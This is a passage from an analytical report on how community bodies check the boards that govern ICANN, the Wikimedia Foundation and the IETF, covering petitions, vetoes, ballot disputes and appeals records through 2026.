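The community's votes within these powers are binding. A rejected amendment is void, and a removed director loses their seat. ICANN has agreed not to dispute the Empowered Community's standing to go to court, and for removals and recalls the community can usually sue without going through an IRP first. But the community can use almost all of these powers only in response to something the board has done. It cannot propose a bylaw, write a policy or direct ICANN's staff. If the board fails to act, the community has no decision to veto and has to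 pursue its case through reconsideration, an IRP or a court.

### A rejection from petition to vote

The most recent attempt to overrule the board concerned a standard bylaw amendment it approved on 3 May 2026, which postponed some of ICANN's periodic reviews. The date comes from emails to the five representatives from Christian Wheeler, an ICANN staff member who supports them (Wheeler (2026), in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period and Draft Rejection Process Termination*).

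1. ICANN's secretary gives notice. It went out on 8 May, and staff counted from 11 May.
2. For 21 days, anyone can ask a Decisional Participant to adopt a petition, under that participant's own rules. A petition against a budget or plan must generally concern a point that someone raised during public comment. This window closed on 1 June.
3. The participant that adopted the petition needs at least one other to support it, within seven days of the window's closing. The deadline was 8 June. Without a second supporter, the process ends automatically.
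4. If it finds one, ICANN convenes a community forum, with a public call and written submissions. Directors and staff can take part. The forum decides nothing.
5. Each participant then has 21 days to support, object or abstain. Silence counts as abstention. Rejecting this amendment would have taken three votes in favour, with no more than one against.

The 2026 petition ended at the third step. Nobody petitioned to reject ICANN's annual budget, the annual budget for its IANA functions or ICANN's five-year plan, although the same notices had also opened periods for doing so.

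The seven days in step 3 run from the end of the petition window, so a participant that files early has longer to find an ally. ALAC filed on the last day, 1 June, and would have been too late if staff had not recalculated the deadline three days earlier and moved it from 31 May.

Participants who do nothing help the board when the community is trying to reject a decision, but hurt the board when it needs the community's approval. A fundamental amendment, for example, fails unless three participants actively support it. This difference explains much of the community's record.

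### The amendment that the board withdrew

In February 2024 the board asked for comments on the broad bylaw amendment that grew out of its wish to protect the grant fund from appeals. The amendment would have let a future cross-community group recommend excluding other kinds of dispute from the Independent Review Process (IRP) or from reconsideration. If the board agreed, the exclusion would have applied without a separate vote of the Empowered Community.

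Under the proposal, five of ICANN's seven supporting organisations and advisory committees, including at least four Decisional Participants, would have had to set up the group, and every organisation that set it up would have had to approve its recommendation. Amending a fundamental bylaw usually requires the approval of only three Decisional Participants. ALAC therefore argued that the new route could close off appeals only where the Empowered Community would have agreed anyway. The opponents' best answer was that the bylaws do not define how such working groups operate, so the rules for giving up a right of appeal could change without a vote. They also asked why a general rule was necessary when only one programme had ever needed an exemption.

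ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2024) lists eight submissions, six of which opposed the proposed bylaws amendment. Five of the six came from the GNSO or groups within it, and the other came from a trade association. The GNSO intended to object formally, while the ASO, the ccNSO and the GAC did not comment. One objection cannot block a fundamental amendment, so the proposal could still have passed if ALAC and two of the three that did not comment had voted for it. The board decided not to put it to a vote. Murphy's *ICANN to kill auction fund bylaws change* (2024) reports that in May the director Becky Burr told the GNSO's council that the amendment was "not going to pass the Empowered Community".

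In August the board published a replacement that covered only grant applications (Murphy, *ICANN U-turns on appeals loophole after community revolt*, 2024). No commenter asked for changes, and the board approved it on 10 November (ICANN, *Notice of Board Approval of Fundamental Bylaws Amendments*, 2024).

This counts as deterrence on the five-outcome scale. Deterrence rarely leaves evidence, but here a director gave the likely vote as the reason for the retreat. Two things made it easier than in a typical dispute. First, the board chose to treat the section it wanted to amend as a fundamental bylaw, although it was not one, because the change would affect procedures that were. Under the standard route, the opponents would have had to find two more participants willing to vote for rejection. Second, the board lost only the wider power by retreating, since the critics were content with an exemption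 for grants.

### Two petitions about overdue reviews

Both formal challenges concerned the reviews from which the community is supposed to learn how ICANN is doing. These began with the Affirmation of Commitments, a 2009 agreement between ICANN and the US Commerce Department. The designers of the 2016 transition proposed moving them into the bylaws so that they would outlast American supervision (Legally India's *CCWG-Accountability*). Community teams carry out the four "Specific Reviews", which cover accountability and transparency, the security and stability of the domain name system, registration data, and the effect of new domain endings on competition and consumers. The accountability review is due every five years.

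The third accountability review finished in 2020. In 2024 the board postponed the fourth by a year. On 19 May 2025 the board deferred it again, with no end date, along with the next reviews of security and registration data.

A month later ALAC petitioned for a community reconsideration request, accusing the board of breaking the bylaws and "usurping" the community's role. According to Murphy (2025) in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, no participant had tried to use the Empowered Community's powers against ICANN before. ALAC had 21 days to find one supporter for a forum, and would then have needed three votes in favour, including its own, to file the request. It found no supporter, so the petition had no effect. The ccNSO objected, and the GNSO's council had a motion to withhold support but postponed the vote until August, when it no longer mattered. The ASO and the GAC took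 no public position (Murphy 2025, *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*).

The bylaw amendment of May 2026 gave ALAC a second, clearer decision to challenge. It added a "transition article" that suspended the overdue reviews while ICANN worked out a new system. ALAC estimated that the suspension could last up to 24 months, plus a 90-day grace period. With a further year for the work itself, the next accountability review might not report before September 2029, nine years after the last one (ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026)). The committee argued that the board had missed its deadlines and was now changing the bylaws to excuse itself. It also complained that ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a review that ended in 2018, and was putting the revenue from new domain endings first.

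The complaint about changing a rule after breaking it is strong, but ALAC weakened its case by saying that the other participants had dismissed its 2025 petition "without explanation", when the ccNSO had published its reasons. ALAC also conceded that it had raised its concerns only in a public comment, not as formal advice to the board.

The ASO used the mailing lists of the five regional address registries to ask its communities whether it should support the petition. Nobody wrote in favour, so it declined (ASO (2026)). The ccNSO's council also declined, after holding a special meeting and considering comments from country-code managers. The GNSO and the GAC sent no support before the deadline. On 9 June the five representatives certified the end of the process in the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026). One of them, ALAC chair Jonathan Zuck,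 had signed the petition eight days earlier. The second petition also had no effect.

### Why nobody joined

The high thresholds don't explain why the petitions failed, because neither got far enough for them to apply. Each needed only one ally to reach a public forum.

The short deadlines mattered less than they seem to. In 2025 the GNSO ran out of time, but it had postponed a motion to refuse support, so a longer period would probably have produced another refusal. In 2026 a week was tight for bodies of volunteers spread across the world. The ASO had to consult five regions, and it declined because it received no supportive replies. That is reasonable for a body that must not invent opinions for its members, but it meant the petition could win the ASO's support only if some members cared enough to write.

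Many of the participants had little reason to get involved. Two of the four reviews deal with generic domain endings, which matter a good deal to registrars and trademark owners but hardly at all to someone who allocates address blocks in Africa or runs a country's domain. The participants' interests differ because the designers wanted a coalition that no single industry could capture. That diversity also makes it unlikely that two of them will find a moderately important complaint urgent in the same week.

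The main reason, though, is that other participants partly agreed with the board. In 2025 the ccNSO shared ALAC's concern about delays but described the review system as a "vicious cycle". It wanted the community to decide what the reviews were for, how many it needed and how much work they should involve before starting another. By 2026 the participants were already doing this through a joint working group, to which every supporting organisation and advisory committee had appointed two members. Under ICANN's *Charter* for the group, appointing members counted as supporting the group, so ALAC had supported it too. The group released its first draft proposals on 4 June 2026, during the week when ALAC was looking for a supporter, and had scheduled a public session on them for 8 June, the day ALAC's deadline expired. Any participant that supported ALAC would have been opposing the transition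 arrangements for a project it was helping to run.

A successful rejection would also have achieved less than ALAC wanted. It would have voided the amendment and left the bylaws as they were, with the reviews still overdue, which the board had already tolerated. To force a review to begin, the community would have needed the same coalition to bring another case before the IRP or a court.

### Should the board have paused the reviews?

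The board argues that the system had become unsustainable. The public page for ICANN's *Review of Reviews* cites years of discussion about streamlining, community complaints about workload, and the third accountability review's conclusion that reviews had to change. Most of the people who carry out these reviews are volunteers or have day jobs. By 2025 ICANN had still not finished implementing the recommendations from 2020, and another review would have added more.

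ALAC draws the opposite conclusion from the same backlog. In its view, if ICANN does not carry out reviewers' recommendations, someone outside its management needs to investigate, and the accountability review was the way to do this.

The board's case is weaker when it cites the third accountability review as support for postponing the fourth. According to a protest from ICANN's internet service providers (ISPCP (2020)), the third review proposed ending the registration data reviews and suspending the security ones. But it left the future of the security reviews to be settled after the fourth accountability review, which it assumed would take place. The bylaws already allow an accountability review team to recommend ending or amending the other reviews. Avri Doria made this point in a comment under Murphy's July 2025 article, adding that the board could not control such a review from outside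 and that the dispute was "about power". Doria's claim about motive is impossible to prove, but the rest of the argument is sound. The board had good reasons to rethink the system but did not need to suspend the accountability review to do so. However, using the review for that purpose would have taken about a year and produced only recommendations.

The joint working group's proposals meet some of ALAC's concerns. ICANN's *Review of Reviews Draft Report* (2026), published on 25 June, would keep an accountability review every five years and add a review of ICANN's whole structure every fifteen. Other reviews would be held on demand. A new scoping committee would collect topics and estimate costs. It could recommend delaying a scheduled review, but only the community could approve the delay. A first deferral, of up to 18 months, would need the agreement of five of the seven supporting organisations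 and advisory committees. A second, of up to 12 months, would need six, and no further deferral would be allowed. Under those rules the board could not have postponed the fourth accountability review by its own resolution, as it did in 2024 and 2025.

The specialised reviews of security, registration data and competition would lose their guaranteed separate slots, and an on-demand review would need the backing of five of the seven bodies, a much harder coalition to build than the one ALAC twice failed to assemble. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) describes general support for the framework among 23 submissions, but also worries that the scoping committee would become a gatekeeper, and several groups wanted to keep a separate security review. ICANN's own security advisory committee accepted the proposal as a compromise.

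The working group has since heavily revised the plan. In the second draft, the accountability review takes over security and registration data, with the option of separate subteams. The first structural review follows two years after the first accountability review. Comments are open until 22 December 2026, and the group aims to finish by ICANN's meeting in March 2027, according to Domain Brief's *Eine ICANN-Arbeitsgruppe will die Überprüfungen auf zwei feste Formate reduzieren*. The constituencies and the board would then have to agree, and ICANN would have to amend its bylaws.

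### Does an unused veto still deter?

Defenders of the Empowered Community can reply that a veto may influence the board without being used. A board that expects trouble will consult first and drop its worst ideas, leaving the community nothing to reject. Before the transition, the NTIA said it hoped the community would rarely, if ever, need to use its powers. BTW Media observes that the same inactivity would also fit a mechanism that is too hard to use, and that the public evidence cannot settle which explanation is true in general.

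The record is a little more conclusive if approvals and rejections are judged separately. For approvals, the board's 2024 retreat is good evidence that the community's veto deters it. The board also obtained the community's consent to fundamental amendments on the oversight of the IANA functions in 2023 and July 2026. In the 2026 vote, four participants were in favour and the GAC abstained. Neither case was controversial, so they show only that the board asks for consent when it has to.

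The evidence suggests that the threat of rejection does little to change the board's proposals. ALAC submitted its objections to the transition article during a comment period that closed on 13 April 2026, and it says that few if any of its recommendations reached the text the board approved three weeks later. The board had little reason to worry, because it had seen ALAC fail to find a single ally the year before. When no one challenges a budget, the reason may be careful consultation, or it may be that four of the five participants would have to vote against it. Nobody has published a record of proposals that the board changed to avoid a petition.

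BTW Media suggests modest changes, including a public hearing before a petition needs its second supporter and more time for complicated amendments. A hearing would at least have made the GNSO and the GAC explain themselves, but ALAC's petitions would probably still have failed because the ccNSO had considered the question and disagreed.

The bylaw changes for the new review system may be the next test of the community's power over the board. If the board treats them as standard amendments, as it did the transition article, they will take effect unless three participants vote to stop them. A participant that dislikes the loss of the security review will therefore do better to object while the working group is still writing its final report.

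## Can Wikipedia's editors overrule the foundation that runs it?

Wikipedia's editors have overruled the Wikimedia Foundation more often than ICANN's constituencies have overruled ICANN, despite having fewer legal rights. They cannot veto the foundation's budget or remove a trustee. But when it forced software on them, or banned an administrator without explaining why, enough of them protested or stopped work that it gave way. They have had less success in disputes about how the foundation governs itself. In 2024 its board refused a charter that would have shared its power, and in 2025 it removed two candidates from a ballot days before the vote and kept them off.

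### Two layers

Editors decide what Wikipedia's articles contain. They debate disagreements in public, and an experienced volunteer then judges which side has the better case under existing policy. The number of editors on each side matters but doesn't decide the outcome alone. Administrators are volunteers who can delete pages, lock articles and block accounts. On the English edition, they gain these powers by passing a public review or winning an election. The December 2025 elections allowed a week for candidates to come forward, five days for discussion and a week for voting, according to *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), an article in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper.

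The Arbitration Committee, a panel of volunteers that acts as the English edition's highest court, handles disputes about conduct that nobody else can settle. It can ban editors and take away administrators' powers. Editors elect its members every year by secret ballot, and nine seats were open in December 2025 (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*, 2025).

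These bodies have sanctioned prominent people. In 2020 the committee restricted the editing of a sitting trustee of the foundation, as The Signpost reported at the time. In June 2026 English Wikipedia banned its co-founder Larry Sanger, who had tried to recruit his followers to help change the rules on how articles represent different viewpoints. Britta Gustafson, an editor since Wikipedia's first year, argues in one of Techdirt's *Wikimedia foundation stories* that Sanger was allowed to propose the change but broke the rules on fair discussion in how he promoted it.

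The Wikimedia Foundation controls everything the editors need to work, and it responds to the lawsuits. Its staff can change the software for everyone and ban a person from every project. Its board can also close a project, as it did with Wikinews, a news site with about 700 active editors in 31 languages. A task force of the board recommended in November 2025 that Wikinews become an archive. In March 2026 an editor complained of the board's "continued silence", and a few weeks later the trustees approved the closure. Editing stopped on 4 May, but the foundation left the articles online for anyone to read or copy.

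### Why a vote is only a recommendation

The foundation has a board of twelve. The board picks five trustees for their expertise, one seat belongs to Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, and six go to candidates chosen by editors and affiliates. Affiliates are independent organisations, such as Wikimedia Deutschland, that support the projects in a country or field. If too many people stand, the affiliates shorten the list, and editors then vote by ranking the candidates. In 2024, twelve candidates competed for four seats (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024, *One election's end, another election's beginning*).

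Editors have no legal right to the result of this vote, although it is called an election. The foundation's first bylaws, from 2003, provided for members. The board dropped membership in 2006, in what The Signpost (2015) describes as a heavy revision, and later versions state that the foundation has no members. A practical argument for this is that legal members need to be identifiable people, and most editors work under pseudonyms. But without members, nobody outside the board has a right to vote trustees in or out.

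Even so, the bylaws gave editors' votes some force until 2020. Under the July 2015 version, three trustees came from "candidates approved through community voting", and the board was to approve those with the most votes. It could reject a winner who failed the legal or other requirements, but it then had to appoint the candidate with the next most votes. Trustees chosen by editors and affiliates also had to hold a majority of the seats, not counting the founder's.

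The Wikimedia Foundation's *Amended Bylaws Articles IV & V* (2020) replaced this on 9 December 2020. Up to eight trustees now come from a "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process". If the board finds a nominee unsuitable, it declares a vacancy and fills the seat itself, with no duty to take the runner-up. The bylaws no longer guarantee community trustees a majority. They only stop the board from appointing an expert if the experts would then outnumber the trustees from the community.

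Wales had objected to the draft, writing in November 2020 that the board's biggest problem was a lack of community representation and control, and that he would only support a version which "explicitly includes community voting". The final text does not mention community voting, but he and the nine others listed all voted for it. *The election that isn't* (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025) points out that large-scale voting continued, perhaps because of the row, and that the foundation did not try to shape the list of candidates. The change therefore made little visible difference for five years.

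The board's best argument for having the final say on who becomes a trustee is that trustees owe legal duties to the foundation and cannot delegate them to an online poll. That justifies a power to refuse an unfit candidate, but not the rest of the 2020 wording, because the board had met the same duties under the same Florida law when it had to appoint the next candidate in line after refusing one.

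### Software, a search engine and a ban

The first big clash was over Media Viewer, a feature the foundation introduced in 2014 that opens an image in an overlay when a reader clicks on it. Many editors disliked it, partly because it hid details of the author and licence, and editors of the German and English editions voted to turn it off by default. In August a German administrator disabled it by editing a script that runs on every page. The foundation switched it back on and then added a new kind of lock, called superprotect, which stopped even administrators from changing the script.

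The foundation's managers had a reasonable case, because a poll of a few hundred editors doesn't represent millions of readers, and hundreds of language editions cannot each run their own version of the software. But by locking out the administrators, the foundation showed that it didn't trust them with their own site. Nearly a thousand people signed a letter of protest. The foundation unlocked the script within weeks and abolished superprotect in November 2015. On the five-outcome scale, the lock counts as a reversal. Media Viewer stayed on by default, so editors had no effect on the original question.

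In June 2025 the foundation proposed a two-week trial of machine-written article summaries that a tenth of readers could choose to see. Editors objected at once, and the foundation paused the trial before any reader took part. The memory of the earlier fight may have helped deter it from going ahead.

The second crisis began on the board. James Heilman, a Canadian doctor who writes much of Wikipedia's medical content, won a community seat in 2015. That December the trustees voted eight to two to remove him, with Heilman casting one of the two votes against. The bylaws allowed a majority to remove any trustee with or without cause, and the people who had elected him had no say. The other trustees said they had lost confidence in him. Heilman attributes his removal partly to his demands for openness about the Knowledge Engine, a search project the foundation was planning with a grant from the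 Knight Foundation, an American charity.

In February 2016 the grant agreement became public, and the plans in it looked much more ambitious than those the foundation had described to editors. The foundation's executive director, Lila Tretikov, denied that she was building a rival to Google. By then some staff had resigned and others were calling on public mailing lists for her to leave. She announced her resignation before the end of the month, and the search engine went no further.

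Editors elected Heilman again in 2017 and the board seated him. Both episodes ended in reversal, but neither was a complete victory for editors. Heilman spent seventeen months off the board, and Tretikov probably could have outlasted the volunteers if her employees had supported her.

The dispute over Fram came closest to a strike. In June 2019 the foundation's Trust and Safety team, which deals with threats and harassment, banned Fram, a long-serving administrator on the English Wikipedia, for a year. It gave no detailed reasons in public and allowed no appeal. The team argued that people who report harassment need confidentiality, especially when they complain about someone powerful, and that editors had a poor record of dealing with productive colleagues who were unpleasant to others. Many editors accepted part of this, but objected that a department in San Francisco had bypassed the disciplinary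 bodies they had set up for such cases and had acted on evidence none of them could see.

Two administrators defied the foundation by unblocking Fram, and it temporarily removed the first one's administrator powers. About twenty more resigned as administrators. The Arbitration Committee wrote to the board in protest, and the board agreed that the committee could review the case using redacted evidence. In September the arbitrators lifted the ban, but they found fault with Fram's conduct and did not restore Fram's administrator role.

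I count this as a decision that was reopened and reversed. The ICANN board reviewed its own decisions on .web and Namecheap and reached the same answer, whereas the decision on Fram went to people whom editors had elected. The fight also led to a permanent Case Review Committee to hear appeals against some of the Trust and Safety team's decisions. Its independence is limited because, according to Bri and colleagues, the foundation invites applications and makes the appointments.

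### The charter that the board turned down

These wins gave editors no formal power over the foundation. The Movement Charter was meant to give them some. A volunteer committee spent more than two years drafting the charter, which mainly proposed a Global Council, representing editors and affiliates, that would take over some decisions on grants, affiliates and technology. Ratification required separate approval from individual editors, affiliates and the board.

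In June and July 2024, about 73% of the editors who took a side voted for the charter, as did about 84% of the affiliates, but the board rejected it. Trustees thought the council would be expensive and its responsibilities unclear, and doubted that it would make decisions better or fairer. The Signpost (2024) quotes a critic's complaint that the quorum for the vote was "only 2% (!) of the eligible voters".

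That is a fair point about the strength of the mandate, but the board would have had the same veto whatever the turnout. The board instead proposed two pilot bodies, one to advise on technology and one to help distribute grants, and both now exist. The charter would have given the council powers that the board could not change alone, whereas the board can change or end the pilots. The vote did not stop the board from refusing the charter, though the pilots are a modest concession. The next year Christophe Henner, a former trustee, described the result as two centres of power that do not share it.

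### The 2025 ballot

Two community seats on the foundation's board came up for election in 2025. Seventeen people applied, twelve were eligible, and in the summer the affiliates chose six of the twelve for the ballot. Under the published timetable, editors would vote first and the board would check the winners' backgrounds afterwards.

On 10 August The Jerusalem Post ran an article about social media posts by one of the six, Ravan Al-Taie, an Iraqi editor active on several Wikimedia committees. The posts were about the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and a few conservative outlets picked up the story. On 21 August, six days before voting was due to begin, the board's Governance Committee and the volunteer Elections Committee moved the checks ahead of the vote, which they postponed to 8 October. They added that no one would replace a candidate who failed the checks.

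On 1 October the board adopted a new Candidate Review Process. Lawyers would now ask, among other things, whether a candidate might create "reputational, financial, operational, or other types of risk" for the foundation. On 3 October the chair, Nataliia Tymkiv, announced that the board had unanimously approved four names. Al-Taie's was missing, and so was that of Lane Rasberry, an American editor of long standing who wrote for The Signpost and campaigned for openness. (The newspaper kept him away from its coverage.)

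In the letter that the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) sent to its mailing list, Tymkiv defended the new order of events, arguing that everyone on the ballot could now take a seat and the board would never have to overturn a result. Interviewers had assessed "judgment, discernment, discretion", which she admitted were subjective. She also wrote that the foundation needed "a strongly unified board" in difficult times, a phrase that angered editors more than anything else in the letter. Trustees Maciej Nadzikiewicz and Lorenzo Losa, whom editors had elected the year before, told Soni (2025), in *The BoT bump*, that the board had debated the matter at length and did not vet people for unanimity. They would not discuss individuals, saying this was normal in any selection.

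On 9 October Victoria Doronina, another trustee elected in 2024, gave her own reasons on the public mailing list. She thought Al-Taie's posts endangered the foundation's reputation and that Rasberry meant to disclose non-public information if elected. Rasberry answered that he only wanted public information to be easier to find. He said the board had cited his lack of experience in collective decision-making, offered him training and invited him to try again in two years. Al-Taie said the newspaper had relied on poor translations and twisted her words, and she accused Doronina of breaching confidentiality.

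Editors and candidates were confused about what could be made public. Rasberry first said publicly that he agreed to any disclosure, then told Soni that the foundation had asked him not to publish its reasons. Editors had understood that the candidates were free to share them. When Soni asked the trustees to clarify, they replied that the board "doesn't recommend" public comments on why candidates fail.

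More than 200 people and 20 Wikimedia organisations signed petitions for one or both candidates, and many promised to boycott the vote. Over 100 editors signed a separate petition for reform. Wikimedia Deutschland suggested that the foundation stop using the word "election". Heilman proposed that an elected group of editors do the vetting, after signing confidentiality agreements that would let them see the lawyers' evidence. This was the most useful suggestion, because it would protect private information without letting the board choose who may join it.

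The boycott made little difference. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025), by an independent commentator on Wikipedia, described turnout during the voting as comparable to earlier years, and two experienced editors thought the same. The ballot had no option to reject every candidate, so some voters asked officials to void their votes. Bobby Shabangu won in the second round of counting with 2,258 votes. Michał Buczyński, who started with 1,298 votes, won in the fifth.

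Doronina apologised to both candidates for any harm she had caused and suspended herself from most board work until the end of the year. Al-Taie had also filed a complaint against her with the committee that enforces the movement's code of conduct. By 19 October four members had voted to decline the complaint and none to accept it, and Soni expected them to cite a lack of jurisdiction. Editors' courts can apparently punish trustees for their editing but not for their conduct on the board.

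The outcome was exposure. The board paid in trust, and the only trustee to suffer personally was the one who had explained herself.

The Wikipedian gives the decision a mixed verdict, which I think is right. It finds Al-Taie's defence unconvincing, says her posts reflect poorly on her judgement, and accepts that checking candidates before a vote makes more sense than checking them afterwards. But it blames the board for changing the rules late and refusing to say what everyone could guess. It also reports a rumour, for which nobody has produced evidence, that Rasberry was dropped only so that Al-Taie would not look singled out.

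The new order also weakened a check on the board. A board that vetoes a winner has to face the thousands of people who voted for them, so it will do so rarely and with good reason. That check is lost when the board vetoes a candidate before the vote, because nobody learns how many votes the candidate would have won.

### Tighter rules for candidates

Trustees promised to reform the process and told Soni that they were starting from a blank slate. On 17 July 2026 the board published draft eligibility criteria, which *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) prints in full.

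A candidate would need an account at least four years old and two years' experience in a listed post within the past six years. The listed posts include seats on an arbitration committee, several Wikimedia committees and the boards of larger affiliates, and a few technical roles with special access. Service on an outside organisation's board would count if the organisation has at least a tenth of the foundation's budget or staff (about 65 employees). Serving as an ordinary administrator, for any length of time, would not be enough.

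The 2025 criteria had already asked for experience on a "collective decision-making body" and significant work in organising the movement, according to Meta-Wiki's *Wikimedia Foundation elections/2025/Candidate application* (2025). These requirements were vague enough for the board to interpret as it pleased, and they seem to have been its grounds for excluding Rasberry. A fixed list is fairer in that people can check in advance whether they qualify, but it is much narrower and favours those who have already risen through bodies that the foundation funds or helps to appoint.

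The criteria would not prevent another dispute like the one over Al-Taie. She may well have met them through her committee work, but the board excluded her over what she had written elsewhere. Under the criteria, the board could still interview candidates and refuse them.

Another clause would bar candidates whom the foundation had removed from its board "for cause". Depending on who decides what counts as cause, it could have kept Heilman from standing in 2017. If the board can remove a trustee and also stop voters from returning them, editors lose the only remedy that has worked for them in a dispute over a board seat.

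By early August editors were discussing ways to get round the proposal. One offered to support almost any active administrator who applied to become a bureaucrat, one of the listed roles. Others replied that small wikis grant the title more easily and that the two-year rule would slow the plan. The board asked for comments, and by 2 August it had said on the discussion page that it expected to refine the criteria. The final rules will matter most in 2027, when the terms of the four trustees elected in 2024 end.

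### Where editors' leverage comes from

| Clash | Outcome | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Superprotect, 2014–15 | Reversal of the lock, none of the software | Administrators' anger, an open letter |
| Heilman's removal, 2015–17 | Reversal | A vote that the board honoured |
| Tretikov, 2016 | Reversal | Staff resignations, a published document |
| Fram, 2019 | Reopening, then reversal | Administrators giving up their tools |
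| Movement Charter, 2024 | No effect | Two votes |
| Struck-off candidates, 2025 | Exposure | Petitions and a partial boycott |

The foundation depends most on the volunteers who keep the site usable. Its roughly 650 employees could not take over blocking vandals and deleting libel in hundreds of languages, so it worried more when twenty administrators stopped work than it would have about a petition with a thousand signatures. Stopping work is also easier than copying the articles to a new site, as a group of Spanish editors did in 2002. But people mostly stop work over things that affect the work. Superprotect and Fram's ban did, while the membership of the board hardly affects what editors do each day. Those who boycotted the 2025 vote withheld only a recommendation.

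Publicity mattered most when there was a document to publish. The Knowledge Engine grant agreement let anyone compare the foundation's plans with its statements, while in 2025 the board gave no reasons. The foundation also had enough money not to fear bad press, after record revenue in the year to June 2025. Publicity can also work against the editors. The press coverage of Al-Taie came when the foundation already faced legal trouble in India and hostile politicians in Washington. The board says it weighed only the candidates' suitability, but its criteria included reputational risk, so outside critics may have influenced the ballot more than the editors did.

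Large numbers of signatures alone have achieved little. In 2026 two petitions asking the foundation to recognise a union of its staff each drew well over 1,200 signatures, more than the superprotect letter. The editors who signed did not threaten any action if the foundation refused. On 27 July the foundation declined and asked for a secret ballot run by the US labour board. Wales supported the decision, saying that some employees had felt pressured to sign union cards. The union's organisers called the foundation's response a delaying tactic.

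The third source of leverage is that many of the foundation's trustees and staff used to be ordinary editors. This helped in 2016, when employees who shared the editors' values turned against their own director. It helped much less in 2025. Two of the three members of the Governance Committee that recommended the exclusions held community seats, and every community trustee voted with the rest of the board. New trustees must give up any governing post they hold in an affiliate within two weeks, and then owe their loyalty to the foundation. Rasberry told Soni that candidates win because they are active in community organisations, which they then have to leave.

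## How do standard-setting nonprofits keep their own leaders in check?

Standard-setting nonprofits restrain their leaders mainly by making them follow a published procedure. An engineer who dislikes a protocol, or an investor who dislikes an accounting rule, can usually object only that the people in charge broke the rules for writing it. A body can therefore follow its own procedure and still produce a standard that fails people who never took part. The IETF and the IFRS Foundation have almost opposite designs. Anyone can join the IETF's work and appeal against its decisions, whereas the IFRS Foundation gives the work to paid experts.

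### How the IETF picks and removes its leaders

The IETF has no members, so nobody can vote. Its working groups write protocols mostly on public email lists. Chairs run each group, and each Area Director supervises several groups. The Area Directors and the IETF's chair form the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents for publication. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) advises on the internet's overall design and hears appeals.

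At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a document moves forward when a working group's chairs judge that the group has reached rough consensus. Under the IETF's rules, 51% support is too little and 99% is more than enough. In meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, which gives a rough sense of each side's strength without a count. Pete Resnick, a long-serving participant, argued in a 2014 memo, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, that chairs should ask whether the group has dealt with each objection and worry less about how many people raised it. One engineer who finds a real flaw can then hold up a popular design, and a company gains little by sending fifty employees to hum. But this approach gives chairs a lot of discretion, and it is hard to show that they used it badly.

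A nominating committee chooses the IESG and the IAB. Its ten voting members come from a random draw of volunteers who have recently attended meetings, chaired groups or written documents, and no more than two can share an employer. The Internet Society appoints the committee's chair, who publishes the list of volunteers and announces in advance which public random numbers, such as lottery results, will decide the draw. A published formula turns those numbers into names, so anyone can check the result. Sitting members of the IESG and the IAB cannot volunteer. The committee interviews candidates, votes in private and fills about half the seats each year, for two-year terms. The IAB must confirm the committee's choices for the IESG, and the Internet Society's trustees must confirm those for the IAB.

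Incumbents would find this random draw much harder to steer than the Wikimedia Foundation's ballot, because they cannot know who will judge them. Twenty people who qualify for the draw, with a similar limit on shared employers, can also petition to recall an Area Director or a member of the IAB before their term ends. The Internet Society then appoints the chair of a recall committee, another random draw selects its voting members, and three-quarters of those voting must agree to the removal. Because terms are so short, it is usually easier to wait for the next nominating committee.

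### What the appeals record shows

Someone who thinks a leader got a particular decision wrong can appeal. Resnick (2006) explained on the IETF's main mailing list that the appeal route depends on the complaint.

| Complaint | Route | Final word |
|---|---|---|
| A working group reached the wrong decision or ignored someone's view | Chair, Area Director, IESG, IAB | IAB |
| The IESG broke the standards process | IETF chair, IESG, IAB | IAB |
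| The rules themselves are unfair | Internet Society's trustees | Trustees |

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) can annul a decision by the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) but cannot make the decision in its place, so a successful appellant has to go back to the IESG, as happens with the board at ICANN. Appeals must begin within two months of the decision becoming public. Unlike cases before ICANN's arbitrators, they are open to anyone and free to file.

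The highest level of appeal, to the Internet Society's trustees, has hardly mattered. Andrew Sullivan, who used to run the society, remembers one attempt to appeal a decision by the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) to the trustees, but it did not qualify because it was about the substance of the decision (Sullivan (2026), in *This Review is for Everyone*, a thread on an internet history list). The trustees are also not wholly separate from the IAB, which appoints some of them and filled one such seat in April (IAB, 2026).

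The IETF lists 58 appeals to the IESG between November 2002 and July 2026. Its page for the IAB lists 27 appeals between February 1995 and October 2025, and the IAB has since ruled on at least one more. Many disputes appear on both lists because the losing party appealed the IESG's decision to the IAB. A few people brought many of the appeals. JFC Morfin, who campaigned mostly over language standards, filed 13 of the 58 IESG appeals, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein filed 11, all of them among the 15 received since December 2024.

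Neither list shows the results of appeals, which are in separate responses. In a sample of sixteen, weighted towards recent years, three appeals succeeded, two got part of what they asked for and eleven failed. Crocker (2003), in *My thoughts about the problems of the IETF*, credits an appeal from the mid-1990s with breaking a blockage that had kept the specifications behind a file-sharing system out of the IETF. In another successful appeal, John Klensin persuaded the IESG that real domain names in a document's examples were no reason to hold up the revised email standard (IESG 2008). In 2023 two engineers asked the IESG to withdraw new guidance on meetings, and it revised the guidance instead. According to Eggert (2023), in *Appeal of current Guidance on in-Person and Online meetings*, the revision was already under way, so the appeal deserves only part of the credit. The eleven failures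 include a challenge to a two-week ban from a mailing list, which the IESG rejected because it thought chairs needed wide latitude on such matters (IESG's *Response to appeal from Todd Glassey dated 26-Nov-2007* (2008)).

Appeals probably have more influence than the formal record shows. A participant in the thread *Appeal records* thought the most effective appeals were conversations in which an Area Director admits a mistake and fixes it, and that nobody was likely to record those.

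### An appeal that succeeded

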